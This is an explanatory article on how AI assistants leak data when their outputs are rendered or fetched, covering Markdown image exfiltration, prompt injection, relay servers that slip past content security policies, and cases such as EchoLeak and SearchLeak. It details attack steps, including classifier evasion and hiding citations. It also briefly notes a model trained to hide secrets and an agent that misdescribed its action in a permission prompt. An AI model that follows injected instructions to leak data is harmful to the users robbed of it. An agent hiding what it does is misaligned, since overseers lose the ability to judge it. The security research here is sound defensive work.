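# Data leaks through the automatic rendering and fetching of AI outputs

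## How showing text can send data

A language model only produces text, and other software, such as a chat window, messaging app or email program, displays it. If the text contains a web address, that software will often contact the server at that address immediately to fetch a picture, a page title or the whole page. The request includes whatever the address contains. If the model has put a customer's name or a password into the address, the server's owner receives it, and the person reading the chat may notice only a small picture.

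*Rendering* is the step that turns a model's text into what the user sees. An *automatic fetch* is a network request that software makes because an address appeared in text, without anyone clicking. If an automatic fetch sends data out of a system without authorisation, security engineers call it *exfiltration*.

### What a web request reveals

A web address, or URL, can carry data to the server it names. After the server's name comes a path to an item on that server, often followed by a question mark and a query string, which can hold search terms, settings or anything else the writer of the address puts there. The browser uses the server's name to find the right machine, then sends it the path and query string. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) starts from this fact and adds that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. Someone can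 therefore collect data through such requests by reading the logs of a server they own, without breaking into anything.

Internet engineers have long considered web addresses a poor place for secrets. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new type of web request that moves the data out of the address, partly because systems are more likely to log an address than the contents of a request. It also repeats the standing recommendation that web software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, or a few pages of text.

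Encryption does not prevent this. As Miessler (2015) explains in *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS*, a secure connection encrypts the whole request, including the address, but only until it reaches the server, which decrypts it. This protects the user from eavesdroppers, but not from a recipient who should never have had the data.

Even a request with no data added to its URL reveals when it was sent and from which network address. Marketers have used this for years, placing an invisible picture in an email to learn whether and when the recipient opened it. WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard for web pages, has a rule to limit this kind of leak. Web pages can ask the browser to delay loading a picture until the reader scrolls near it, but the standard requires browsers to ignore that request if the reader has disabled scripts. Otherwise a site could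 estimate how far down the page such a reader had scrolled from which pictures the browser requested and when.

### From the model's text to the browser's request

Suppose someone in Leeds asks a chat assistant whether to take an umbrella on Saturday, and the town's name came up earlier in the conversation. There is no attacker, and the only "private data" is that name.

1. The model writes a sentence about rain and, below it, a line of Markdown that calls for a picture of a cloud: an exclamation mark, a short description in square brackets, and an address in round brackets. The address points to a weather site, and its tail contains the word "Leeds" so that the site can choose the right picture. So far all of this is text.
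2. The chat window converts the Markdown into HTML, the code of web pages. The line becomes an image element with the address inside it. Still nothing has left.
3. The browser comes to the image element and sends a request for that address to the weather site. **The data leaves at this point.**
4. The weather site records the request, "Leeds" and all, and returns a picture, which the browser displays.

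Markdown is older than any of the products discussed here. According to *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024), John Gruber released it in 2004, with help from Aaron Swartz, as a plain-text format based on how people already marked emphasis and headings in emails. It came with a script for converting it into web page code, so the second step, conversion, is what Markdown is for. The third step, fetching the image, is also ordinary. Under WHATWG's standard, browsers fetch images immediately by default and may offer the option to load them only on demand.

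The request goes out before any picture comes back, so the data leaks even if the user sees only a broken-image icon. The model in this example has no network access, and the browser makes the request. A company can therefore withhold every tool from its model, including web search and email, and still leave it a way to send data out if the chat window loads pictures from anywhere.

A browser fetches an image automatically, but with an ordinary link it waits for the user to click. The user can inspect the address first or ignore the link. This is a weak safeguard, since an attacker can give the link an inviting label, but it does leave the decision to a person. Pandoc's *Images*, a page from the manual of a document converter, explains that in Markdown an exclamation mark directly in front of a link turns it into an image. Attacks that need no action from the victim beyond ordinary use of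 the product are called *zero-click*. The security firm Aim Labs applied the term to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes as a longer variant of attacks already familiar from a dozen products.

Loading an image in the chat window is the simplest kind of automatic fetch, but there are others. A trusted server may relay the request, a messaging app may build a preview of a link, or an email program may load the pictures in a message. An agent (a model that operates tools) may retrieve a page itself, and a preview pane may run web page code that the model has just written.

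### How an outsider gets to choose the address

In the umbrella example, the model composed the address to help the user. An outside attacker who wants data has to get the model to compose a different address. The usual method is *prompt injection*, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes the problem to how models take in text. They receive the operator's rules, the user's question and the contents of the web page as one sequence, and cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison separates this from jailbreaking, where a user persuades a model to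 say something its maker forbids. Prompt injection harms the user, but developers who confuse it with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it because they see embarrassing answers as the model vendor's problem.

An automatic fetch can also deliver the attacker's instructions to the model. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) study assistants that preview any address in a conversation and add the page's title and description to the model's context, without the user requesting or seeing this. They call the resulting attack *implicit* prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user knowingly opens the document containing the instructions. In the sequence they describe, the assistant previews a page, the model follows instructions in the page's description, a tool sends private data to the attacker's server, and the user receives a good summary of the page. Only the user's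 question and the summary appear on screen, so checking the summary alone would not reveal the leak.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a short test for whether a product is open to this kind of theft. The product has to combine:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have influenced;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off.

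An email assistant has access to private data and is exposed to hostile text from the moment it is switched on, since anyone can send its owner a message. Automatic fetching adds the third condition, a way to send data out. Willison lists reports of such attacks on more than a dozen products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, GitHub Copilot Chat, Slack and xAI's Grok. He notes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way out. The other two conditions are harder to remove, because an assistant without private data is not much use and nobody has found a dependable way to keep hostile text out of a mailbox or a search result. Some products claim to filter out 95% of attacks, but Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

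### The confused deputy

The underlying fault is decades older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

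Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for two parties, with some authority from each, and had no way to keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Hardy also insisted that the code for writing the output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare later added the extra permission. Code that displays Markdown images can become unsafe in a similar way. Loading images from any address is tolerable as long as the people who write the text know what they are putting in it. But if the program is connected to a model that can read someone's mailbox and also reads messages from strangers, an attacker can use the same code to steal the mail.

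Lan and colleagues apply Hardy's idea to AI agents, with one difference. Tymshare's compiler mixed up whose authority it was using, while an agent has trouble with what its user meant, because it cannot reliably tell the user's request to fetch a page from a further request written on that page. This problem is harder to fix because Hardy's remedy depends on a token that sentences in a model's input do not carry. The token, called a *capability*, both names a file and carries the permission to write to it, so a customer could pass the compiler only the access the customer already had.

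### Covert channels and side channels

Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, traces the term *covert channel* to a 1973 paper by Butler Lampson on programs that share a computer but should not be able to pass each other information. *An Insight to Covert Channels* (2013) gives Lampson's definition as a channel that was neither designed nor intended to transfer information. Read strictly, that would exclude web addresses, which are designed to carry information. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives a looser definition that fits them better, in which a channel is covert when someone uses it secretly and against its stated purpose. In its example, Alice telephones Bob at midnight and hangs up as soon as he answers, which they have agreed means he should leave the front door open. The telephone company provides the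 line for conversation, and a wiretap would record none.

A *side channel* needs no such agreement. Randal describes how British intelligence bugged a telephone in the Egyptian embassy in London in 1956 and worked out the settings of the cipher machine next to it from the clicks it made as an unsuspecting clerk set it up. In Randal's terms, the sender in a covert channel works with the receiver, while the sender in a side channel is the victim. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) instead treats a side channel as a covert channel in which the sender is not an accomplice, but it also distinguishes the two by whether the sender cooperates.

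Rendering can leak data by accident or be used to send it deliberately. In the umbrella example, the browser's ordinary request to a weather site reveals that somebody in Leeds is asking about Saturday. A sender could use the same request on purpose to get data out. *Your Processor Leaks Information* notes that closing a path to a cooperating sender also closes it to accidental leaks. The reverse is not guaranteed, because a filter that catches careless leaks may miss a sender that is trying to get past it.

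### Three kinds of sender

Most of the published cases involve **a model deceived by an outsider**. The model follows text that an attacker wrote and has no aim of its own to leak anything. Randal's test does not quite settle how to classify these cases, because somebody composed the message deliberately but the sender is not colluding with the receiver. Lan and colleagues call them side channels. This kind dominates the public record partly because of what people collect. Willison's running list, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, defines exfiltration attacks as prompt injection attacks, so it could not contain any other kind.

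**A model can leak data by mistake**, without an attacker. If an address it composes to be helpful contains a medical condition instead of Leeds, a stranger's server log now holds a health record. The best evidence that this happens comes from ordinary software. In version 9 of .NET, its platform for building applications, Microsoft began stripping query strings from certain logs by default because they often contain sensitive data. People put that data there without meaning any harm, and a model that builds addresses from a conversation can do the same.

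**A model that leaks on purpose** does so because of its weights, the numbers that training sets, for instance after somebody has tampered with the training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a demonstration called TrojanStego, in which researchers trained models to hide short secrets in normal-looking prose, so it is possible to build such a model. The paper also cautions against suspecting one too quickly, because most of the malicious agent behaviour observed does not require tampered weights, and a clean model that follows instructions on a hostile web page can leak the same credentials.

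Willison's three conditions describe a model that has been deceived. A model that leaks by mistake or by design needs only two of them, private data and a way to send it out. Keeping untrusted content away from a model therefore doesn't stop these leaks, whereas closing the way out works against all three kinds. An investigator who has only the receiving server's log could not tell which kind of sender was responsible, because the entry would look the same in each case. That requires a record of what the model had read before it wrote the address, and sometimes an examination of the model itself.

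## Images loaded by the chat window

Loading a picture in a chat answer is the simplest kind of automatic fetch and one of the most common ways AI products leak data. The attack follows the same steps as the umbrella example, except that the model is following an attacker's written instructions about which server to name in the picture's address and which private details to add.

The company behind the assistant has little evidence of the leak, because the user's browser sends the request directly to the attacker's server. The user sees whatever image that server returns, if it is visible at all. In *Google AI Studio* (2024), a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a transparent one-pixel image. In another Google product, leaving the image's description blank had much the same effect. *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, the security firm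 Checkmarx's report on tests from October 2025, describes a demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot Chat in which no image appeared but the request still went out.

The American non-profit MITRE lists this technique as *LLM Response Rendering* (AML.T0077) in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE defines it as getting a model to respond with private information that is hidden from the user once the user's software renders the response. The model's answer contains the data in plain text, but the chat window displays an image in place of that text.

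### The first reports, in 2023

Rehberger reported the flaw to OpenAI and Microsoft in early April 2023. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which later became Copilot, could answer questions about the web page a user had open. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how an attacker could use a single comment or advertisement on that page to take control of the assistant and steal anything else on the page. In Rehberger's demonstration, the model didn't output the image for a couple of turns, so the leak came well after it read the hostile text. The attacker's server then received a short summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from further down the page.

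Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, describes a report by Roman Samoilenko, who found the same flaw in ChatGPT that month. Samoilenko also used a single-pixel image, but delivered the instructions through a web page that altered whatever a visitor copied from it, so that the visitor would paste the attacker's text into ChatGPT without noticing.

Microsoft had a fix in place by mid-June, but OpenAI did not introduce its first countermeasure until December. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme in early 2023, and Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (2026) that the company showed little interest in fixing the problem. That September, he still listed ChatGPT's flaw as one OpenAI "won't fix", although Anthropic had already fixed the same flaw in Claude. The day before OpenAI's countermeasure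 appeared, a live demonstration with a consenting victim still sent the victim's conversation to Rehberger's server, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*.

Two other reports from 2023, both by Embrace The Red, concerned tools for developers. *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* covers a Microsoft site for trying out models, and *Google Cloud Vertex AI* covers Google's equivalent. Rehberger rated both flaws as only medium in severity because neither product could yet pull in outside content by itself. A victim would have had to paste the hostile text into the chat. People do this when they want a document analysed, but an attacker cannot count on it. Google accepted the Vertex AI report within 22 minutes and rated the problem high in impact and low in likelihood.

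### Documents and source code, in 2024

That limit did not last, because the next products were built to read other people's material. In Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, Rehberger imagines a company loading its customer list into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded files. One customer has written instructions into the description field of their own record. When someone at the company asks about that customer, the answer includes an image whose address contains another customer's email and code. The attack could also leak sales figures from a second document uploaded alongside the list. Rehberger gave Google 132 days, then published the details while the flaw was still unfixed. The NotebookLM team then contacted him and deployed a fix within days.

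GitHub Copilot Chat, an extension to the code editor VS Code, sends source code to a model along with the programmer's questions. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* shows that a comment in a source file could make the model copy earlier parts of the conversation into an image address. Programmers routinely open code that strangers wrote, so an attacker only has to publish code containing such a comment. GitHub confirmed the bug and said it was already tracking it internally.

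In August 2024, the Google AI Studio case showed that a single answer could leak data from many files. In the attack, an employee uploads performance reviews for analysis, and one of them contains hidden instructions. The model follows them and writes an invisible image for each file, with a summary of that file in the image's address. When the browser loads the images, it sends the attacker the summaries of all the other employees' reviews. Rehberger also exploited the flaw with instructions placed in the frames of a video. Google's security intake gave no date for a fix, so Rehberger raised the flaw publicly with a Google employee on X, and Google fixed it within 24 hours.

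### How the vendors fixed it

Microsoft (2025) divides defences against prompt injection into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Training a model to ignore hostile text is probabilistic. Microsoft says it blocked images in the model's output after Rehberger's report. This defence is deterministic because the image does not load even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

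Websites can restrict where a page loads images from, usually with a *Content Security Policy* (CSP) that they send to the browser along with the page. The policy lists the sites the page may load from, with separate lists for images, scripts and other resources. The browser checks an image's address against the image list before requesting it, and does not send the request if the site is not listed. Unless a developer adds a policy, the page can load images from any site.

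Bing Chat's policy allowed images from four Bing addresses so that the assistant could still show users the pictures it created. Rehberger could see this from outside because browsers receive the policy in readable form. Outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's countermeasure in the same way, because it checked each image address using criteria that the company did not publish at the time.

Other vendors changed the chat window itself. The table gives the dates from Rehberger's accounts.

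| Product | Reported | Fix confirmed | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | CSP allows images from a few Microsoft sites |
| ChatGPT | Early April 2023 | December 2023, partial | Checks each image address, at first only in the web app |
| Azure AI Playground | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | Breaks the image notation with an added space |
| Vertex AI | 30 August 2023 | 19 October 2023 | Displays no images or links |
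| NotebookLM | 4 December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | Blocks the leak; method not published |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | 12 June 2024 | Blocks outside images (accounts differ on how) |
| Google AI Studio | By 7 August 2024 | Within 24 hours of the public post | Shows image tags as text |

In the Azure fix, Microsoft inserted a space into the model's Markdown so that the chat window no longer recognised it as an image. This is simple to do, but it blocks only Markdown images. Images in another notation may still load, as Rehberger found when he returned to AI Studio in 2024. Markdown images worked only occasionally, but asking the model for an HTML image tag worked immediately. AI Studio had no CSP. A suitable one would have stopped both versions, because the browser applies it to the request regardless of the image's notation.

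Displaying no images at all gives an attacker even fewer ways to get data out. Rehberger thought this was probably the best fix for Vertex AI, whose users didn't need images in the chat. In 2024, Copilot Chat seemed to Rehberger to have stopped displaying Markdown images, but Willison writes in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub disabled only those from untrusted sites. Either change would have stopped the reported attack. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, GitHub later turned off all images in the Copilot Chat on its website, after a researcher found a way in June 2025 to get data past its CSP using GitHub's own servers.

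An allowlist lets the chat window load useful images from trusted sites, but it has to be kept accurate. Willison recounts that in September 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that the content security policy (CSP) for Salesforce's AI agents still allowed images from an expired domain that anyone could buy. The researchers registered the domain and received data about sales leads in their server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control over the links its agents may produce. Google Bard had a different weakness in 2023, because its CSP allowed a Google domain on which outsiders could run their own scripts.

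### The same flaw in new products

By the second half of 2025, the technique was more than two years old and several good fixes were public. But companies still released new products that were vulnerable to it, and they disagreed about whether this was a flaw.

Continue, an open-source coding assistant for VS Code, handled this kind of leak best. *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue*, by the security firm VerSprite, describes two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker's instructions sit in a comment in a local file, and the programmer only has to ask about that file. In the other, they sit on a web page, and the programmer must first approve a request to fetch it. Either way, the assistant could open the file where developers keep passwords and access keys, then leak its contents through an image. VerSprite reported the flaw on 20 August 2025. Continue's developers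 released a fix the next day, in a preview version that asks the user before loading an outside image and restricts access to certain files.

Dify, an open-source platform for building applications on language models, had the flaw in its default setup in December 2025. In *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*, a researcher writing as veganmosfet describes building a chatbot from one of Dify's templates and giving it two PDFs, one of which contained hidden text. When the user asked about a particular topic, the chatbot retrieved that text, and the user's name was sent out in an image address. Dify's chat window displayed outside images and applied no content security policy (CSP) to them by default. Everyone who builds on the template gets the same display code unless they change it, so the flaw can extend beyond one company's chat window. The write-up records no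 response from Dify and no fix.

Checkmarx showed that Copilot Chat could leak an access key from a developer's environment after reading a hostile online resource. It reported this to Microsoft on 15 October 2025, and Microsoft closed the report without a fix on 4 November. Microsoft replied that the behaviour "does not meet our classification for a security vulnerability" because it needed several non-default actions by the user, did not reproduce reliably, and came with warnings. It added that it expects users to work in environments where they review and trust the code they run.

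In that reply, Microsoft does not deny that the data leaked. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own article from July of that year, which says that the company counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as data exfiltration. Microsoft has a point about likelihood, since Checkmarx concedes that getting the assistant to read the hostile material can be complicated. But programmers often use an assistant to understand code they have not reviewed yet.

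Checkmarx also named Google's Gemini as vulnerable, though the flaw it found is milder. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that Gemini does not display images with outside addresses, which rules out attacks like EchoLeak. Checkmarx agrees. The leak it found in Gemini uses an ordinary link with data in its address and works only if the user clicks. Google received that report on 5 October 2025 and closed it four days later as infeasible to fix and not severe enough to track as a security bug.

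Google took longer to deal with images in Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent that it released in November 2025. The editor is based on Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed. Rehberger had reported an image leak in Windsurf in May 2025 and wanted to know whether Antigravity had it too. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* shows that it did. Text in a source file could make the agent read a developer's secrets and send them out in an image request.

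Willison quotes another researcher who reported the same leak to Google and was told that it was "intended behavior". Google then published a page of known issues and said that it was working on fixes but would not pay rewards for reports of these issues. According to a discussion thread on Brian Lovin's website, Google admitted on that page that the agent is cautious about sensitive files but that there is "no enforcement".

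The leak still worked in June 2026, when Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, demonstrated that they could get Antigravity to send out a planted access key by displaying an image in the chat. The agent asked for permission, but it described the step as making a harmless debugging aid and showed neither the command nor the destination, and the user approved it. Asking first, as Continue now does, therefore helps only if the permission prompt shows the real address. Odson and Morris add that this kind of leak has become common enough for vendors to classify it as expected behaviour.

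### Why it keeps coming back

Each product has its own display code, so a fix in one does not protect the others. Google has had image leaks in Vertex AI, Bard, NotebookLM, AI Studio, Antigravity and its programming notebook Colab, even though the Gemini team had a working defence. Even within ChatGPT, OpenAI first added its address check to the web app, while the iPhone app at the time remained open to the original attack. Looking back in 2026, Embrace The Red wrote that the remaining practical risk is that some of a company's developers may not know about or use a good defence the company already has.

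People also want the feature that causes the leak. Chat assistants show charts, generated pictures and product photos, and Markdown handles images along with headings and lists. Archestra's *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags*, a software vendor's post, attributes the recurrence to teams turning on Markdown because a designer wants nice headings, which brings the image leak with it. The post calls for an image proxy, a server that fetches pictures on the user's behalf, and a list of permitted addresses. Both are extra work, and nobody using the chat window normally would notice that they are missing.

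The danger may also appear after the display code is written, as it did with Tymshare's compiler. In Colab, the image leak was minor at first because the assistant did not yet read the contents of notebooks, which may come from strangers. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger reported it anyway and warned Google that a later feature would probably make it severe. Google fixed the leak without paying a reward. By the time Colab began passing notebook contents to the model, hostile text in a notebook could still change the assistant's answers but could no longer send data out through an image.

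## Requests relayed by trusted servers

A Content Security Policy (CSP) limits which sites a browser loads images from, but not what those sites then do with the request. Suppose a chat window may load images only from its maker's own servers, and one of those servers will fetch any web address a visitor gives it. An attacker can then get the model to write an image address that points to this permitted server and includes a second address for it to fetch. The second address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen data. The browser sends the request because the first address is for a site on its list. The permitted server then fetches the second address, which sends the data to the attacker.

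That second request is a *server-side fetch*, meaning that a company's server makes it instead of the user's browser. Many ordinary features need one. An image search engine has to download the picture someone wants to look up, and a messaging service has to open a link to show a preview. *Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) is an attack that uses such a feature to make a server contact an address the attacker chooses.

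If a permitted site lets anyone publish programs on it, an attacker doesn't need a relay, because they can collect the data with a program hosted there.

### Google Bard, 2023

Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, had this second weakness. In 2023, Google gave it extensions that could read a user's Gmail, Drive and Docs. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger, working with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, exploited them. An attacker could share a Google document containing instructions with someone who had not asked for it, and Bard would follow the instructions when it read the document.

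Bard displayed Markdown images, but its CSP blocked images from Rehberger's own server. The policy allowed any address on Google's main domain, including those of Google Apps Script, which lets anyone write a small program that runs on Google's servers when somebody visits its address. Rehberger wrote one that copied the data in each request into a Google document, and he found a setting that let anyone call it without logging in. The CSP allowed an image address that pointed to this program.

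The victim's browser sent the stolen text to one Google service, and the text ended up in the attacker's document in another. A company watching its network for connections to unfamiliar sites would have seen only traffic to Google.

Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack*, an explanation for non-specialists, uses the case to show how attackers connect glitches in several parts of a complicated system. Most of the parts in this case, though, were working as Google intended. Apps Script was meant to run public programs, and Bard to read documents and show pictures from Google. The attack was still fiddly to build. Unlike other chatbots, Bard needed worked examples before it would put the data in the right place, and Rehberger succeeded only on the tenth try. The demonstration sent out the first 20 words of the conversation.

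Willison, in *Hacking Google Bard*, called this the first reported prompt injection attack on Bard's new access to personal documents. Rehberger reported it to Google on 19 September 2023. A month later he asked about progress because he wanted to show the attack at a conference. Google confirmed it had fixed the flaw. The CSP had not changed and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger suspected that Google was now filtering data out of image addresses. Such filtering would have stopped his attack even with Apps Script still on the list of permitted sites.

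### EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and adds relevant passages to the model's input, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Outsiders cannot log in to an organisation's Copilot, but they can email the organisation's employees, and a later search may add that email to the model's input alongside confidential files.

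In January 2025, Aim Labs reported a way to exploit this, which it published as EchoLeak on 11 June. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by the team's head, Ravia (2025), describes the protections the attack had to get past.

The first was a classifier that screened incoming text for prompt injection. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as a request to its recipient, with no mention of an AI system. Ravia says that nobody has enough data to train such a classifier properly, because hostile instructions can be written in any language or tone and on any subject. This wording is also inherently hard to catch, since office workers constantly receive emails asking them to gather information.

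The next defense was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. The filter missed one Markdown notation for links, in which the address is written separately from the link's text. Aim Labs used this notation in a working attack, but the victim still had to click the link. The filter also missed images written this way, which the browser fetches without a click.

At this point the CSP worked as intended and blocked the browser from loading a picture from the attacker's server. Aim Labs therefore needed a permitted site that would pass the request on. Bing Chat's CSP had listed four addresses, but Microsoft 365 Copilot's had about thirty entries, some covering every subdomain of a large service such as Bing, SharePoint or Teams.

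Aim Labs started with SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and building internal websites. SharePoint Online no longer lets customers put their own server code in its pages, so the method used against Bard was not available. Browser code would not help either, because a browser loading an image does not run code it gets back. SharePoint itself would have to make the onward request. Aim Labs found a SharePoint function that did this to embed material from other sites, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams function also made the onward request, without requiring an invitation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study of the attack, identifies this function as part of the Teams preview system.

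Copilot normally cites the messages and files it draws on, which could have led the victim to the hostile email. The email therefore included an instruction to leave it out of the answer, with a false compliance reason, and Copilot followed the instruction. Reddy and Gujral add that the image would have looked like an ordinary broken picture.

The attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the earlier conversation and any files that Copilot had retrieved. The attacker did not need to know what the company held, because the email had the model pick out the most sensitive item. Copilot had to retrieve the email first, so Aim Labs made it long and divided it into sections on common office subjects. A question about any of these subjects could then lead Copilot to retrieve the email.

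Ravia compares the email to a program with few permissions that uses a more powerful program to reach files it could not open itself. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with Copilot as the deputy. The Teams preview service was a second deputy. It was on Copilot's list of permitted sites, and anyone who could get an address to it could take advantage of that status.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as a first, as do Reddy and Gujral, but their claims differ. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then, which is hard to reconcile with the working demonstrations against Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Bard two years earlier. Ravia's claim is narrower and holds up better. In earlier attacks, the user had to point the chatbot at the hostile material, or the attacker could take only limited data. In Rehberger's Bard demonstration, for example, the user went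 to the hostile document. With EchoLeak, an employee only had to ask Copilot about their work.

Microsoft began fixing the flaw on its own servers in April 2025 and finished in May, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia says that no customer setting could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also changed Copilot to strip images and the overlooked link notation from outside material. This removes one way of getting an image into an answer, but it does not stop permitted sites from fetching addresses for strangers, and Aim Labs' published list of those sites included Bing.

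### SearchLeak, 2026

A year later, on 15 June 2026, the security firm Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes an attack that uses Bing as the relay. The attack exploits a flaw (CVE-2026-42824) in Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files.

The attack began with a link to a search page on Microsoft's own site. The link contained search terms, which Copilot treated as instructions and carried out as soon as the page opened. The victim had to click the link, but the attacker did not need to get Copilot to retrieve an email. Varonis had already used this method in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. The United Nations University (UNU) lists SearchLeak as related to a third Varonis finding, CoSnitch.

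This route also avoids one of the defences that Reddy and Gujral recommend after EchoLeak, which is to mark outside text so that the model does not follow instructions in it. The attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's question, where there would have been no reason to mark it.

Copilot did have a defence against images in its answers. Microsoft's software wrapped the answer in a code block, which makes the browser show an image tag as text, as in Google's fix for AI Studio. The principle is sound. The trouble was *when* Microsoft's software did the wrapping. Chat assistants usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, which engineers call streaming, so the events came in this order:

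1. Copilot began its answer, which included an image tag with the stolen data in its address.
2. The browser displayed the part that had arrived, came to the image tag and sent the request.
3. Copilot finished the answer, and Microsoft's software wrapped it in a code block.
4. The image tag became harmless text, after the data had gone.

Varonis calls this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The cleaning step was unlikely to act first because it could not start until the answer was complete, while the browser could request the image as soon as it received the image tag. The user might have briefly noticed an odd-looking answer, but anyone who inspected the finished answer would have seen the defence apparently working.

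Varonis recommends cleaning the output at the moment of display and treating everything that streams from the model as untrusted until then. Cleaning a stream is harder than cleaning a finished answer because an image tag may arrive in several pieces, so the software has to hold back any text that could be the start of one. The software could instead wait for the complete answer and clean it before showing it, but without streaming the assistant feels slower.

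The CSP check ran before the request left, but it allowed the request because the address pointed to Bing, which was on the list. Bing lets people search with a picture by entering its address, and Bing's servers then download the picture to analyse it. The model's image address called this feature and gave it an address on the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the path. In Varonis's demonstration, the attacker's log received the subject line of an email that contained a security code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that such codes often stay valid for several minutes, long enough for an attacker to use them. The attacker could also have obtained meeting notes, salary files and anything else that the signed-in employee could open.

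Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's official record of 4 June, rates SearchLeak as critical but gives it a medium score of 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The critical label is Microsoft's own judgement of severity, while CVSS applies a fixed formula to a short list of properties. According to the record, an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet, with little difficulty and without an account, and could seriously damage confidentiality. The CVSS score is lower because the attack didn't alter or disable anything and required someone to click. An otherwise identical flaw that needed no click would score 7.5.

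Microsoft's label seems the better guide here. CVSS counts a click as an obstacle because users can decline to click, but this link led to a genuine Microsoft site. Anti-phishing tools that judge a link by its domain would have allowed it, and most employees would have trusted it. Varonis advises users to look out for links to Microsoft services with long, encoded queries, but that is hard to do while working through an inbox.

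Microsoft's record says that nobody had exploited the flaw and that the company had already "fully mitigated" it.

### ReLeak, 2026

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The network security company Cato Networks had since bought Aim Security, and the team is now called Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as successors to EchoLeak. All three are zero-click and start with an email.

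The three attacks start the same way but differ in how the data leaves. The email sits unopened in the victim's inbox until an ordinary question causes Copilot to retrieve it, and the model then follows the instructions inside. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of the attacks.

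| Route | CVE number | What contacts the attacker's server | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | CVE-2026-124115 | Bing's servers | 15 November |
| Link in a file that Copilot creates | CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot runs | CVE-2026-78501 | The code itself, from inside its sandbox | 17 September |

The image route used Bing much as SearchLeak did, but it did not require a click. In the Russian-language news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), Antipov (2026) says that Cato notified Microsoft of the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft had recorded SearchLeak as fully mitigated nearly eight weeks before 29 July. Its June fix therefore apparently broke some other part of the SearchLeak attack and left Bing usable as a relay.

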